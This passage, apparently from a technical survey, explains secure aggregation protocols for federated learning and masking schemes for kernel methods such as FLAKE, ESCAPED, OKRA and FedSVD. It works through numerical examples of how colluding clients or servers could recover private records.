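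Clients 3 and 4 still have to mask their inputs, although nobody asked for those inputs to be protected. If client 4 colluded with clients 2 and 5, the three would know their own inputs and the total, so an unmasked input from client 3 would reveal client 1's. *Collusion-Resilient Hierarchical Secure Aggregation with Heterogeneous Security Constraints* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) extends this approach to networks with relays, and *Multi-Server Secure Aggregation with Arbitrary Collusion and Heterogeneous Security Constraints* (2026) extends it to several servers. In most multi-server cases, the minimum randomness depends on the largest number of inputs that the masks have to protect at once against the worst coalition.

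## Cut the cost, and see who must now be honest

The 2017 protocol is slow in large rounds because each client shares masks and secrets with every other client. Most of the more efficient protocols make each client depend on a smaller group. The secret-sharing threshold then applies to that group, so a coalition far too small to break the 2017 protocol may succeed if enough of its members are in the group.

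### Fewer neighbours

*Secure Single-Server Aggregation with (Poly)Logarithmic Overhead* (Bell, Bonawitz and colleagues, 2020) gives each client a small set of random neighbours. A client has pairwise masks only with its neighbours, and only they hold secret shares of its masking key and self-mask seed. The number of neighbours grows with the logarithm of the number of clients. According to the paper, the semi-honest version can handle a billion clients with the same overhead per client that the 2017 protocol had with a thousand.

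If each of 1,000 clients has 100 neighbours, a client generates 100 pairwise masks instead of 999. If 100 clients drop out before uploading, each has about 90 surviving neighbours, so the server regenerates about 900 + 100 × 90 = 9,900 masks instead of 90,900.

For privacy, the honest clients must stay connected to each other through shared masks. Suppose six clients form a ring, each sharing masks only with the client on either side, and hold the values 12, 7, 30, 5, 21 and 9. If clients 3 and 6 collude with the server, the coalition can remove every mask that involves them, leaving only the pairwise masks between clients 1 and 2 and between clients 4 and 5. The coalition adds up each pair's uploads and gets 19 and 26, when it should have learned only the total, 45. A client that drops out before uploading weakens the ring in the same way, because the server rebuilds its masking key.

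Security also requires that each client have fewer colluding neighbours than the local threshold, the number of shares that rebuild that client's secrets. This condition is much harder to meet. Suppose each client has 20 neighbours, the local threshold is 11, and 20 per cent of all clients collude. The probability that all 20 of a client's neighbours collude, which would cut it off from the other honest clients, is 0.2²⁰, or about 1 in 10¹⁴. But the probability that 11 or more collude is about 5.6 in 10,000. With 800 honest clients in the round, the coalition could read at least one client's update in about a third of rounds.

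More neighbours solve the problem quickly. The table keeps the local threshold just above half and treats each neighbour as an independent draw.

| Neighbours | Local threshold | Chance that enough neighbours of a given client collude | Average rounds per exposed client, with 800 honest clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 11 | 5.6 in 10,000 | 2 |
| 50 | 26 | 5 in 10 million | 2,500 |
| 100 | 51 | 5 in a trillion | 240 million |

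Raising the local threshold is less effective because of dropouts. With 20 neighbours and a local threshold of 15, the chance that enough neighbours collude falls to about 2 in 10 million. But the server then can't rebuild a client's secret if six or more of that client's neighbours drop out. If each neighbour has a 10 per cent chance of dropping out, this happens to about 1.1 per cent of clients. A single missing secret leaves a mask in the total, so nearly every round with 1,000 clients would fail.

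These probabilities assume that colluders become a client's neighbours only by chance. In the version *Flamingo* describes, each client picks some neighbours at random and also becomes a neighbour of every client that picks it. If the colluders all picked the same client, they could surround it. Semi-honest clients would not do this, but the random choice is one more step they must carry out honestly.

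Choi, Sohn and colleagues (2020), in *Communication-Computation Efficient Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning*, had the same idea independently. They connect each pair of clients with a fixed probability and let each client set its own threshold. Each client needs more neighbours, a number that grows with √(n log n), but the scheme still used 20 to 30 per cent of the resources of the 2017 protocol. They tried to reconstruct photographs of faces from the masked uploads and failed, which is evidence that the masks work, but this doesn't test what a client's neighbours could do by pooling their shares.

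### One mask to rebuild

With sparse graphs, the server still has to do extra work for each client that drops out. *LightSecAgg* (So, He and colleagues, 2021) avoids this by having the server rebuild only one mask, the sum of the masks on the uploads it received.

Each client draws its own mask independently and encodes it into shares for the other clients. In a three-client example, a client with the mask z draws a random number r and computes the shares −z + r for client 1, 2z + r for client 2 and z + r for client 3. It keeps its own share and sends the other two. The table uses the values 12, 7 and 30, with 10, 33 and 50 as the random numbers r, and does the arithmetic modulo 97.

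| Client | Value | Mask | Upload | Share for client 1 | Share for client 2 | Share for client 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 45 | 57 | 62 | 3 | 55 |
| 2 | 7 | 20 | 27 | 13 | 73 | 53 |
| 3 | 30 | 81 | 14 | 66 | 18 | 34 |

Suppose client 1 drops out before uploading. The server has 27 + 14 = 41 and needs the sum of the masks of clients 2 and 3. Client 2 adds the shares it holds from those two clients and sends 73 + 18 = 91. Client 3 does the same and sends 53 + 34 = 87. The server subtracts 87 from 91 to get 4, the sum of the masks 20 and 81 modulo 97. It then computes 41 − 4 = 37, the sum of 7 and 30.

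Client 1 doesn't need a self-mask. If its upload of 57 arrives late, the server has only the sum of the other two masks, so the 57 stays hidden. A single colluder is also harmless, because the random number r hides the mask in any one share. But clients 2 and 3 together could recover client 1's mask, 45, by subtracting 55 from 3.

The general scheme, like the earlier information-theoretic results, requires at least U clients to finish and allows up to T clients to collude with the server, where T < U. Each client splits its mask into U − T pieces, adds T random pieces, and encodes them so that any U shares can recover the mask. Each share is 1/(U − T) the length of the update.

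Protecting against more colluders therefore takes more bandwidth. Suppose 100 clients each have a 3.25-megabyte update and at least 70 will finish. To tolerate 50 colluders, each client must send 99 shares of 162.5 kilobytes, or 16 megabytes in total. Tolerating 69 colluders makes each share as long as the update and raises the total to 322 megabytes. In the 2017 protocol, the keys and shares for 100 clients would total only kilobytes.

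Privacy also breaks down gradually. In the example with T = 50 and U = 70, a server with 51 colluders can cancel the random pieces and learn one equation for each group of 20 entries in an honest client's update. With 70 colluders, it can recover the whole update.

Clients can send the shares of their masks while they train, since the masks don't depend on the update. Tests by So and colleagues used up to 200 clients, with protection against half of them colluding. A full training round was up to 12.7 times faster than with the 2017 protocol and 4.1 times faster than with a sparse graph. For their largest model, the speedups fell to 3.4 and 1.7 times, because training itself took much longer.

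The scheme also works when clients upload at different times. Pairwise masks cancel only if the clients know in advance whose updates the server will add together. Here, each client has its own mask, so the server can combine updates from different rounds and ask for the matching shares.

### A committee removes the masks

Training a model takes hundreds or thousands of sums, and the protocols described so far need new keys or masks for each one. *Flamingo* avoids this with the reusable secrets introduced earlier. Clients also work out their neighbours for each round from shared information, without asking the server.

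A small, randomly chosen committee of clients, called decryptors, removes the masks, and each decryptor holds a share of a decryption key. Every other client sends one message containing its masked update and encrypted copies of the secrets used to generate its masks, and can then leave. The decryptors follow the same either-or rule as the clients in the 2017 protocol.

In a test of ten sums, *Flamingo* was three times as fast as the protocol of Bell and colleagues, including setup time. Training a network to recognise handwritten characters took about 40 minutes instead of 3.5 hours. The sums also included more clients, because a phone with a poor connection has to stay online for only one message.

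But every client's privacy now depends on the same committee. In a sparse graph, colluding neighbours expose one client, whereas a server that colludes with enough decryptors can recover the masks of every client in the round. If the server has kept the encrypted secrets from earlier rounds that used the same committee key, the coalition can recover those masks too.

The guarantee in *Flamingo* holds only if colluding decryptors and decryptors that drop out together make up less than a third of the committee. If 20 per cent of the population colludes, a randomly chosen committee of 60 will include 20 or more colluders about 1 per cent of the time, which is enough to break the guarantee even with no dropouts. Adding more ordinary clients doesn't help, because the limit applies only to the committee. The committee therefore has to be large enough for the expected level of collusion, or come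 from a more trustworthy group.

### One message per client

A committee can also remove the masks without reconstructing any single client's secrets. In one-shot private aggregation (OPA), each client generates its mask from a short key using a function that preserves addition, so applying the function to the sum of the keys gives the sum of the masks. The committee adds up its shares of the clients' keys, and the server learns only the total key.

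The next table illustrates this with a toy function that multiplies the key by a public number modulo 97. The public number changes every round and is 31 in this example. Any two committee members can rebuild a key, and the table shows the shares of two members, A and B.

| Client | Value | Key | Mask | Upload | Share for A | Share for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 4 | 27 | 39 | 24 | 44 |
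| 2 | 7 | 9 | 85 | 92 | 42 | 75 |
| 3 | 30 | 15 | 77 | 10 | 66 | 20 |
| Sum modulo 97 | 49 | 28 | 92 | 44 | 35 | 42 |

A sends the server 35 and B sends 42. Working modulo 97, the server computes 2 × 35 − 42 = 28, the sum of the keys. It multiplies 28 by 31 to get 92, the sum of the masks, and subtracts that from 44 to get −48, which is 49.

If client 3 drops out, A and B leave out its shares and send 66 and 22. The server uses these to compute 13, the sum of the first two keys, and has nothing to repair. If client 3's upload arrives late, it stays hidden because nobody has revealed that client's key.

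Two colluding committee members can expose any client. For client 1, they compute 2 × 24 − 44 = 4, which gives the mask, 27, and the value, 39 − 27 = 12. The server can also expose a client alone if it breaks the rules and gets two different sums from the committee. For example, it can subtract 13 from 28 to get client 3's key, 15. The committee must therefore answer only one request per round, which is all a semi-honest server makes.

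Multiplying by a single public number would not be secure, because anyone who knew one entry of an update could work out the key and read the rest. Real versions use a key of thousands of numbers, combine it with public random numbers to produce each entry of the mask, and round the results. The rounding hides the key but makes the sum of the masks slightly inaccurate. Zhou (2026) proves that with n clients the error can be as large as n in *NFSA*, a protocol that builds on OPA. Clients therefore multiply their values by a factor larger than n before masking them, and the server divides by the same factor at the end. With 1,000 clients, this adds about 10 bits to each entry.

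Li, Lin and colleagues used a similar approach in LERNA, where clients set up their secret shares once and reuse them. Zhou notes that each committee member must handle several gigabytes of data during setup.

*Willow* (Bell-Clark, Gascón and colleagues at Google, 2024) lets clients send their single message at any time, without waiting for each other. Each client encrypts its update with its own key, then encrypts that key so that only the committee can decrypt it. The server adds up the encrypted updates and, separately, the encrypted keys. The committee decrypts the total key, much like in the additive encryption described earlier, and the server uses it to decrypt the total update. Each client encrypts its key only once, however large the committee is.

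The committee does more work in return. According to *DisAgg*, it needs two rounds of setup and two of decryption, and the second decryption round makes up for members that have dropped out. Its members must also keep their secrets between rounds. Zhou considers Willow a better fit for a single large count than for the repeated sums of federated learning. As in OPA, the server can recover any client's update if it colludes with enough committee members.

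### Newer ways to divide the work

In OPA, the server must compute a very large mask, and each client must do slow calculations to generate its own. *DisAgg* avoids masks. Each client splits its update into encrypted secret shares and sends them, through the server, to a committee of randomly chosen clients, the Aggregators. Each Aggregator adds up its shares, and the server rebuilds the total from any t_r of these sums. Up to t_c colluding Aggregators learn nothing, where t_c is smaller than t_r. The larger the gap between t_c and t_r, the more entries of the update fit in each share.

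The committee size depends on how many clients collude or drop out. The main tests assumed that 10 per cent of clients collude and 10 per cent drop out, and kept the chance of exceeding either limit below about one in a trillion. The next table gives times in seconds for 100,000 clients with updates of 100,000 entries.

| | OPA | DisAgg |
|---|---|---|
| Committee size | 461 | 830 |
| Setup | 51 | 14 |
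| Computation per client | 27.8 | 6.2 |
| Computation per committee member | 0.2 | 18.8 |
| Server's computation | 211 | 8.9 |
| Total, including data transfer | 298 | 65 |

The experiment simulated the clients on one machine and estimated the transfer times from typical 5G speeds. DisAgg was faster overall, but it shifts the load to the Aggregators, which are ordinary phones. With a million clients and a million entries, each Aggregator would download more than 12 gigabytes per round in the fastest configuration, compared with 32 megabytes for OPA. A larger committee would cut this to about 269 megabytes, and DisAgg would still be three times as fast as OPA. When the server waited for clients with slow 3G connections, DisAgg was slower than OPA.

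The Aggregators must also be a random sample. The server picks them, so this relies on the server being honest-but-curious and drawing them fairly. A dishonest server could fill the committee with colluders, as in the earlier client-selection attack. *DisAgg* suggests using a public source of randomness to prevent this.

Zhou reduces the committee's work instead. In OPA, the server forwards an encrypted share of every client's key to every committee member. In NFSA, each client agrees on a secret in advance with each committee member, so both can generate the same random-looking number each round. The client subtracts that number from the member's share and sends the result to the server, which does not forward it to the committee.

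In the previous example, the clients' shares for member A were 24, 42 and 66. If the numbers they have in common with A this round are 61, 15 and 88, the server receives the differences modulo 97, which are 60, 27 and 75 and add to 65. Member A generates the same three numbers, adds them to get 67, and sends only that total. The server computes 65 + 67 = 132, or 35 modulo 97, which is A's share of the total key, as before.

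NFSA also packs several entries into one before masking, so it needs fewer masks. For example, 17 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 5 and 3 when divided by 7, so it can stand for the pair (2, 3). Likewise, 16 stands for (1, 2). Adding 17 and 16 gives 33, which stands for (3, 5), the sum of the two pairs.

With 100 clients, five committee members and a model of 818,000 parameters, packing four entries together cut each client's computing time from 26 seconds in OPA to 6.5. The data each committee member handled fell from 19.25 megabytes to 0.19.

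Five is a very small committee, though. Zhou proves that NFSA is private if fewer than T members collude with the server, where T is the number needed to rebuild a key, and that it can finish if up to M − T of the M members drop out. With five members and T = 3, three colluding members can expose all 100 clients. If 20 per cent of the population colludes and the members are a random sample, about 6 per cent of committees will have at least three colluders.

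A larger committee would be safer but would increase each client's upload. Each key in these tests has 8,192 numbers of 180 bits, so a client uploads about 184 kilobytes for each committee member. For 100 members, that would be 18 megabytes, compared with 3.3 megabytes for the model update itself. The scheme allows several secrets to be packed into each share, which would reduce the upload.

The hybrid scheme in *One-Shot Secure Aggregation*, called Hyb-Agg, has no committee, but its pairwise masks cancel only if every client uploads, and its tests had no dropouts. The suggested fix is to share the mask seeds among the clients, as in the 2017 protocol, which would bring back a threshold and the extra messages. Each client still generates a mask for every other client. Uploads grow twelvefold only when the updates fill the encrypted messages well. For updates of about 4,000 entries, they grew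 about 24-fold.

The last table compares the protocols. Every coalition includes the server. The message counts are for an ordinary client in one sum and leave out public keys, one-time setup and committee duties.

| Protocol | Messages per client | Dropouts tolerated | Smallest coalition that exposes one client |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 protocol | 3 | n − t clients | Any t clients |
| Sparse graph | 3, plus the choice of neighbours | Any, if enough of each client's neighbours remain to rebuild its secrets | A local threshold of that client's neighbours |
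| LightSecAgg | 3 | n − U clients | Any U clients; partial leak from T + 1 |
| Flamingo | 1 | Ordinary clients; decryptors that drop out or collude must be under a third | Enough decryptors to use the decryption key |
| OPA | 1 | Ordinary clients; for malicious security, the same one-third limit on the committee | Enough committee members to rebuild a key |
| Willow | 1 | Ordinary clients and some committee members | Enough committee members to decrypt a key |
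| DisAgg | 1 | Ordinary clients and A − t_r of the A Aggregators | t_r Aggregators; partial leak above t_c |
| NFSA | 1 | Ordinary clients and M − T of the M committee members | T committee members |
| Hyb-Agg | 1 | None | All the other clients, if its security claim holds |

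## Mask the data itself when the server needs more than a sum

Every protocol so far gives the server a sum, which is all that federated averaging needs, but some methods need more. A support vector machine, for example, learns to classify patients by comparing their records. To train one across several hospitals, the server needs a measure of similarity for every pair of records, including pairs split between two hospitals.

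That measure usually starts from the inner product, which multiplies matching entries and adds the results. For the records (3, 6) and (6, 3), it is 3 × 6 + 6 × 3 = 36. The Gram matrix is the table of inner products for all pairs of records, and the server can use it to compute the common similarity measures, known as kernels. For example, each record's inner product with itself is 45, so the squared distance between the two records is 45 − 2 × 36 + 45 = 18.

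Secure aggregation can't provide this table directly. A hospital can compute inner products among its own records, but an inner product between hospital A's record and hospital B's depends on both records and can't be split into a part that A knows and a part that B knows. In the protocols below, clients mask their records by multiplication instead of addition.

### FLAKE step by step

In *A Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning Approach for Kernel methods*, Hannemann, Ünal and colleagues (2023) designed FLAKE for clinical data, where they considered added noise unacceptable. Each client holds a matrix with one row per record and one column per feature, such as age or blood pressure. All clients use the same f features.

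1. The clients pick a leader at random. The leader draws a seed and sends it to the others in encrypted form through the server.
2. Each client uses the seed to generate the same random matrix N, which has f columns and k rows, with k larger than f. N stays the same for all clients and all rounds.
3. Each client draws its own left inverse of N, a matrix L for which LN = I, the identity matrix. Because N has more rows than columns, it has infinitely many left inverses.
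4. A client with the records A uploads A′ = A L (NNᵀ)^(1/2). The T swaps rows and columns, and the last factor is the symmetric matrix that gives NNᵀ when multiplied by itself.
5. The server computes A′B′ᵀ for each pair of clients, assembles the Gram matrix and trains the model.

The result is exact because the masks cancel:

A′B′ᵀ = A L_A (NNᵀ)^(1/2) (NNᵀ)^(1/2) L_Bᵀ Bᵀ = A (L_A N)(L_B N)ᵀ Bᵀ = ABᵀ.

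On four datasets, FLAKE scored the same as a support vector machine trained on the pooled records. With three clients holding 8,000 records each, masking took a client under 0.003 seconds and computing the Gram matrix took the server about a second, compared with almost nine minutes for training. When a client gets new records, it masks and sends only those.

Hannemann and colleagues analyse three cases for semi-honest parties:

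- **Colluding clients** learn nothing about the others' records, since they hold only the seed and their own data, and the server sends them nothing back.
- **A curious server** on its own, they argue, learns neither the records nor the number of features.
- **A server that colludes with a client** can unmask everyone's records, because the client knows N. They concede this case.

The first case holds only while the server keeps the trained model to itself. A kernel support vector machine usually stores some of its training records, the support vectors, and compares new patients with them. In FLAKE, these records are masked. If the server sent the finished model to the hospitals, each hospital could unmask the others' support vectors.

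### One mask for everybody

Every client multiplies its data by the same matrix, even though the clients have separate left inverses. This follows from the singular value decomposition N = U S Vᵀ, where UᵀU = I, V is a square matrix with VᵀV = VVᵀ = I, and S is diagonal with positive entries.

1. NNᵀ = U S Vᵀ V S Uᵀ = U S² Uᵀ, so its square root is U S Uᵀ.
2. LN = I means that L U S Vᵀ = I. Multiplying both sides on the right by V and then by S⁻¹ gives L U = V S⁻¹.
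3. The mask is therefore L (NNᵀ)^(1/2) = L U S Uᵀ = V S⁻¹ S Uᵀ = V Uᵀ.

L has dropped out. Whichever left inverse a client draws, it uploads A Q, where Q = V Uᵀ depends only on N.

Take an N with two columns and the rows (2, −4), (2, 2) and (1, 4). Its columns, (2, 2, 1) and (−4, 2, 4), are at right angles and have lengths 3 and 6. In this case V is the identity matrix, and the rows of Q are the columns of N scaled to length 1: (2/3, 2/3, 1/3) and (−2/3, 1/3, 2/3). To mask the record (3, 6), a client takes 3 times the first row plus 6 times the second:

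(2, 2, 1) + (−4, 2, 4) = (−2, 4, 5).

| Record | Masked record | Inner product with the first record | With the second | With the third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 6) | (−2, 4, 5) | 45 | 36 | 27 |
| (6, 3) | (2, 5, 4) | 36 | 45 | 27 |
| (3, 3) | (0, 3, 3) | 27 | 27 | 18 |

The inner products are the same whether we compute them from the original or the masked records.

Hannemann and colleagues have clients draw a new L in every iteration so that the server can't tell whether a client has changed its data. But L drops out and N stays the same, so an unchanged record gives the same masked row every time, and the server can detect changes by comparing uploads.

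Truly separate masks would give wrong inner products between clients. Suppose hospital B flipped the sign of the first row of Q. Its record (6, 3) would become (−6, −3, 0), whose inner product with (−2, 4, 5) is 0 instead of 36. In general, suppose masks Q_A and Q_B each preserve inner products within one client's data. They also preserve inner products between the two clients only if Q_A Q_Bᵀ is the identity matrix. Each row of Q_A then has inner product 1 with the matching row of Q_B, and since both rows have length 1, they must be identical. So any scheme of this kind that gives exact inner products from one masked upload per client has to use the same mask for all clients.

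### What a curious server can read off

A masked matrix has one row per record, so the server can see how many records each hospital has. When the records are of patients with a particular disease, the masked weights in federated averaging were meant to hide this count.

The server can also spot duplicates, because identical records produce identical masked rows. For example, a patient whose data is the same at two hospitals shows up as a match.

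The claim that FLAKE hides the number of features is also false. Each masked record in the example has three entries, but the last is always one-third of the sum of the first two. The masked matrix therefore has rank 2, meaning that only two of its rows are independent. Q preserves rank, so the original data also has rank 2, which here is the number of features.

In general, pooled data with f features has rank f if it includes at least f independent records and no feature is an exact combination of the others. The clinical datasets in the paper include both cases where the rank equals f and cases where it is lower.

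| Dataset | Records | Features | What the rank tells the server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 768 | 8 | 8 features |
| Breast cancer | 569 | 10 | 10 features |
| HIV | 766 | 924 | Only a lower limit, at most 766 |

The first two rows assume that no feature is redundant. Even for the HIV data, the server also learns an upper limit on f, because the masked rows are always longer than f.

The Gram matrix has the same rank as the data, so a server that receives the exact Gram matrix can find the number of features from it. No better mask could prevent this, because it is output leakage and would remain even if a trusted outsider computed the matrix.

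The number of features is rarely sensitive, but other information in the Gram matrix can be. The HIV data consists of protein sequences from the virus. *ESCAPED* (Ünal, Akgün and Pfeifer, 2020), which uses the same dataset, describes it as one-hot encoded: each position in the sequence has a group of columns, with a 1 in the column for the amino acid found there and 0 in the rest. The inner product of two records is therefore the number of positions at which the viruses match, so the server learns how similar any two patients' viruses are, even if the patients attend different hospitals. Very similar viruses can suggest that one person infected the other.

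### How one client exposes the rest

A hospital that knows N can compute Q, and multiplying a masked record by Qᵀ restores the original. For example, the masked record (0, 3, 3) has an inner product of 3 with both (2/3, 2/3, 1/3) and (−2/3, 1/3, 2/3), so the original record was (3, 3). If one hospital colludes with the server, every other hospital's records are exposed.

It would be natural to look for a way to hide N from the clients, but this wouldn't help. Suppose the colluding hospital knows nothing about N and owns the first two records, while the third belongs to somebody else. The server knows from the Gram matrix that the third record (x, y) has an inner product of 27 with each of them:

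3x + 6y = 27 and 6x + 3y = 27.

The only solution is x = 3 and y = 3. The coalition has used nothing but its own records and the permitted output.

With f features, f independent known records are enough to recover every other record in the same way. Liu, Giannella and Kargupta pointed this out in 2006, in *An Attacker’s View of Distance Preserving Maps for Privacy Preserving Data Mining*, for any mask that preserves distances and fixes the origin. If the diabetes data were split evenly among three hospitals, each would hold 256 records, far more than the 8 it would need.

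Fewer known records can also expose private data. If the colluding hospital owned only (3, 6), the server would still know that 3x + 6y = 27 and x² + y² = 18. Two records fit, (3, 3) and (0.6, 4.2), and if the features are whole numbers, only (3, 3) remains. Giannella, Liu and Kargupta (2009), in *Breaching Euclidean Distance-Preserving Data Perturbation Using Few Known Inputs*, tested this kind of attack on a real dataset with 16 features. With 4 known records, an attacker could estimate an unknown record to within 7 per cent with probability above 0.8. The attacker didn't need to be told which masked records corresponded to the known ones, because the attack began by matching them.

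The known records can also come from patients. Giannella and colleagues note that each patient knows their own record, and a small group of patients could pool theirs. An employee of the server's operator who has been a patient at one of the hospitals already knows one record.

### Why "infinitely many inputs fit" is not a proof

In the second case, where the server is curious, the uploads don't determine the data. Let O be any f × f matrix with OOᵀ = I (a rotation or reflection). The records AO with the mask OᵀQ produce the same upload as the records A with the mask Q, because (AO)(OᵀQ) = AQ. A and AO also have the same Gram matrix. There are infinitely many such matrices O, so the server can't single out the true records.

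This shows only that the server can't be certain without other information. Someone who knows that a salary is between 50,000 and 50,001 dollars also has infinitely many candidates for the exact number. The protection depends on which candidates are plausible.

In the three-record example, the server can narrow infinitely many candidates to two if it knows that both features are counts, so every entry is a non-negative integer. The third record's inner product with itself is 18, and the only way to write 18 as a sum of two squares is 9 + 9, so the record is (3, 3). The other two records each have an inner product of 45 with themselves, which can only be 9 + 36, so each is (3, 6) or (6, 3). They can't be equal, because their inner product with each other is 36, not 45. The two remaining candidates differ only in the order of the columns, so the server has recovered the records up to that order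 without help from any client.

Even data without such patterns can be at risk if the server has a sample of data from similar people. Masking by rotation turns the cloud of data points but doesn't change its shape. Liu and colleagues exploited this by lining up the directions in which the masked data varied most with the corresponding directions in the sample. They tested the attack on age, years of education and weekly working hours from US census data. A separate sample 5 per cent the size of the hidden data was enough to recover values close to the originals.

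The attack fails if the data varies equally in all directions. The attacker also has to test both signs for each direction, so the work doubles with each feature. The diabetes data has 8 features, which gives 256 combinations, but 924 features give far too many to test this way.

A simulator, as in the proofs for sums, gives a more useful guarantee. Hannemann and colleagues require only that N be random and of full rank, but if its entries are independent draws from a normal distribution, Q is equally likely to be any mask of its size. Someone who knew only the Gram matrix and the width k could then make up records with the right inner products, mask them with a fresh Q, and get uploads with exactly the same distribution as the real ones. A server that colludes with no one therefore learns only the Gram matrix and k. Whether this protects patients depends on what the Gram matrix reveals about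 them.

### ESCAPED: masks between pairs of clients

ESCAPED (2020) gives the server the same table but has the clients work in pairs. Suppose Alice has the record X = (3, 6) and Bob has Y = (6, 3). Alice picks a random mask a = (1, 4) and a random number α = 5. Bob picks the mask b = (4, 1).

1. Alice sends Bob X − a = (2, 2) and αa = (5, 20). Bob sends Alice Y − b = (2, 2).
2. Alice computes the inner product of a and Y − b, which is 10, and sends it to the server with α.
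3. Bob computes the inner product of X − a and Y, which is 18, and that of αa and b, which is 40. He sends both to the server.
4. The server computes 10 + 18 + 40/5 = 36, the inner product of X and Y.

Each client also sends the inner products among its own records, and the patients' class labels are not masked. Ünal and colleagues treat these labels as harmless, but in the HIV data the labels show which of a patient's cell receptors the virus uses.

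Every pair of clients must carry out these steps, and the matrices they exchange are as large as the data. For three clients with 1,000 records each, Hannemann and colleagues measured 1.24 seconds of masking per client for ESCAPED and 0.0015 seconds for FLAKE.

Ünal and colleagues state that a server colluding with one client obtains the other clients' inputs. For example, the server knows that α is 5, so if Bob colludes, they can divide αa by 5 to get a, then add a to X − a to recover X. The guarantee against a curious server has the same weak points as FLAKE's because it also depends on the number of features staying hidden and on the non-uniqueness argument.

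The paper's claim that any group of clients learns nothing without the server is also doubtful. The proof treats X − a and αa as unrelated random matrices, but both contain the same a, so Bob needs only one unknown number, α, to recover Alice's entire dataset.

Suppose the data is one-hot encoded, Alice's record is (1, 0), and her mask is (4, 7) with α = 5. Bob receives (−3, −7) and (20, 35), and knows that the record is (−3 + 20s, −7 + 35s), where s = 1/α. The first entry must be 0 or 1. If it is 0, s is 0.15 and the second entry is −1.75, which is impossible. If it is 1, s is 0.2 and the second entry is 0, so the record is (1, 0). Bob can use the same s to unmask all of Alice's other records. He does this while following the protocol and without help from the server.

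### OKRA: wider data, the same weakness

OKRA is a successor to FLAKE for medical images, which have so many features that computing FLAKE's mask becomes slow. Hannemann, Swaminathan and colleagues tested it on 6,400 brain scans of 65,536 pixels each and 12,500 blood cell images of 30,000 values each (*Private, Efficient and Scalable Kernel Learning for Medical Image Analysis*, 2024). The clients again share a seed and use it to generate smaller masks, which they arrange along the diagonal of a large matrix. They shuffle the features before masking.

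Each client nominally has its own masks, but one client's mask times the conjugate transpose of another's must be the identity matrix. By the argument above, this makes the masks equal, so one colluding client can unmask everyone's data, as in FLAKE.

The extra length of the masked rows contains no information and doesn't protect the images, although the paper also argues that an attacker with similar images can't reconstruct the originals because the masked rows are longer and belong to a different feature space. From the inner products, the server can construct a version of the data that has no more columns than the original and differs from it only by a rotation or reflection. It can then proceed as Liu and colleagues did. With tens of thousands of pixels, the number of sign combinations would stop that particular attack, so any protection comes from the number of features.

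OKRA is also meant to hide the size of the images. The rank of the whole masked matrix gives only a lower limit on the number of pixels, because there are fewer scans than pixels. The small masks along the diagonal reveal more, because each one produces its own group of columns with its own rank. If each group covers fewer pixels than there are scans, the server can add up the ranks to count every pixel except redundant ones, such as those that are black in every scan.

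### FedSVD and the trusted authority

Some analyses need the singular value decomposition of the pooled data, X = U Σ Vᵀ. This decomposition is the basis of principal component analysis, which condenses many features into a few, and it can solve linear regression. *Practical Lossless Federated Singular Vector Decomposition over Billion-Scale Data* (Chai, Wang and colleagues, 2021) proposed FedSVD, a method for computing the decomposition that masks the data on both sides.

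A trusted authority generates two random orthogonal matrices, P and Q. It sends P to every client and sends client i only its own slice of Q, Q_i. Each client computes P X_i Q_i from its part of the data X, and the server adds these up with ordinary secure aggregation to get P X Q. This product has the same singular values, Σ, as X, and the clients can remove the masks from the other two factors of its singular value decomposition.

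Masking on both sides protects more than FLAKE's single mask. P mixes the rows and Q mixes the columns, so the masked matrix does not preserve inner products between individual records. If both masks were fully random, the server could learn only the matrix's dimensions and singular values from it.

However, the authority could unmask everything if it colluded with the server. It can delete the masks and go offline after handing them out, which limits the chances of a later break-in.

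For speed, Chai and colleagues build the masks from blocks of 1,000 rows and columns along the diagonal. With these masks, FedSVD decomposed a matrix of 50 billion entries in 16.3 hours. They estimate that a method based on homomorphic encryption would take 15 years on a matrix 500 times smaller. Smaller blocks protect the data less. On images of handwritten digits masked with blocks of 10, an attack that knew the block size and looked for statistically independent signals produced results with a correlation of 0.32 with the originals. The correlation was 0.13 both for random guesses and for the attack on blocks of 1,000.

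The privacy argument is again that infinitely many inputs fit the masked matrix, but it doesn't cover the end of the protocol. To recover its part of V, each client sends the server Q_iᵀR_i, where R_i is a random matrix the client generates. Chai and colleagues argue that this product looks random and so leaks nothing. But the server can multiply P X Q by it. Because the slices of Q are orthogonal to each other, all the other clients' data cancels, leaving P X_i R_i, a single client's contribution that secure aggregation was supposed to hide. If any other client reveals P, the server can work out all the inner products between the rows of X_i. Chai and colleagues' designs for principal component analysis and linear regression avoid this problem because clients don't send Q_iᵀR_i.

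The results themselves reveal a good deal to the clients. Each client ends up with U and Σ, from which it can compute XXᵀ = U Σ Σᵀ Uᵀ, the sum of all the clients' X_iX_iᵀ. With two clients, the default in the experiments, either one could subtract its own X_iX_iᵀ and get the other's inner products exactly. If the two held different features of the same patients, each would learn how similar any two patients were in the other's data.

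### A shared multiplier

The same weakness appears when the mask is a single number. *PRoVEFL* (Kasyap, Pradhan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which several servers look for suspicious updates before averaging. Comparing and sorting encrypted numbers is slow, so all the clients multiply their encrypted updates by the same secret random number r, and the servers decrypt only results multiplied by r. Because r is positive, the values keep their order, which is enough to find outliers.

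If the secret multiplier r is 7 and two clients have the values 4 and 3, the servers see 28 and 21. Without knowing r, they can tell that the values are in the ratio 4 to 3, and they can recognize any value of zero because it stays zero. If the first client colludes with a server, they can divide 28 by 4 to get r, then divide 21 by 7 to get the other client's value, 3.

Kasyap and colleagues identify this collusion attack and add a small random number to each masked result, so that dividing the result by the client's value no longer gives r exactly. To keep the values in order, the added number must be less than half of r times the smallest gap between them, which makes it too small to hide them. Suppose r is 1,000, the values are whole numbers, and the random additions are 137 and 62. The servers receive 4,137 and 3,062. The colluding client divides 4,137 by its own value of 4 and estimates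 r as 1,034. Dividing 3,062 by this estimate gives 2.96, so the coalition learns that the other client's value is 3 without knowing r exactly.

### Can each client have its own mask?

One-shot schemes of this type need a common mask for exact results, but may not need one for approximate results. *Geometric Data Perturbation with Noisy-Anchor Alignment for Privacy-Preserving Collaborative Learning* (Nosaka, Suetake and colleagues, 2026) studies organisations that each rotate and shift their data with a different secret transformation, so one organisation's secret no longer unmasks the others' data. But the server then receives data in incompatible coordinates, and a model trained on all of it performs badly.

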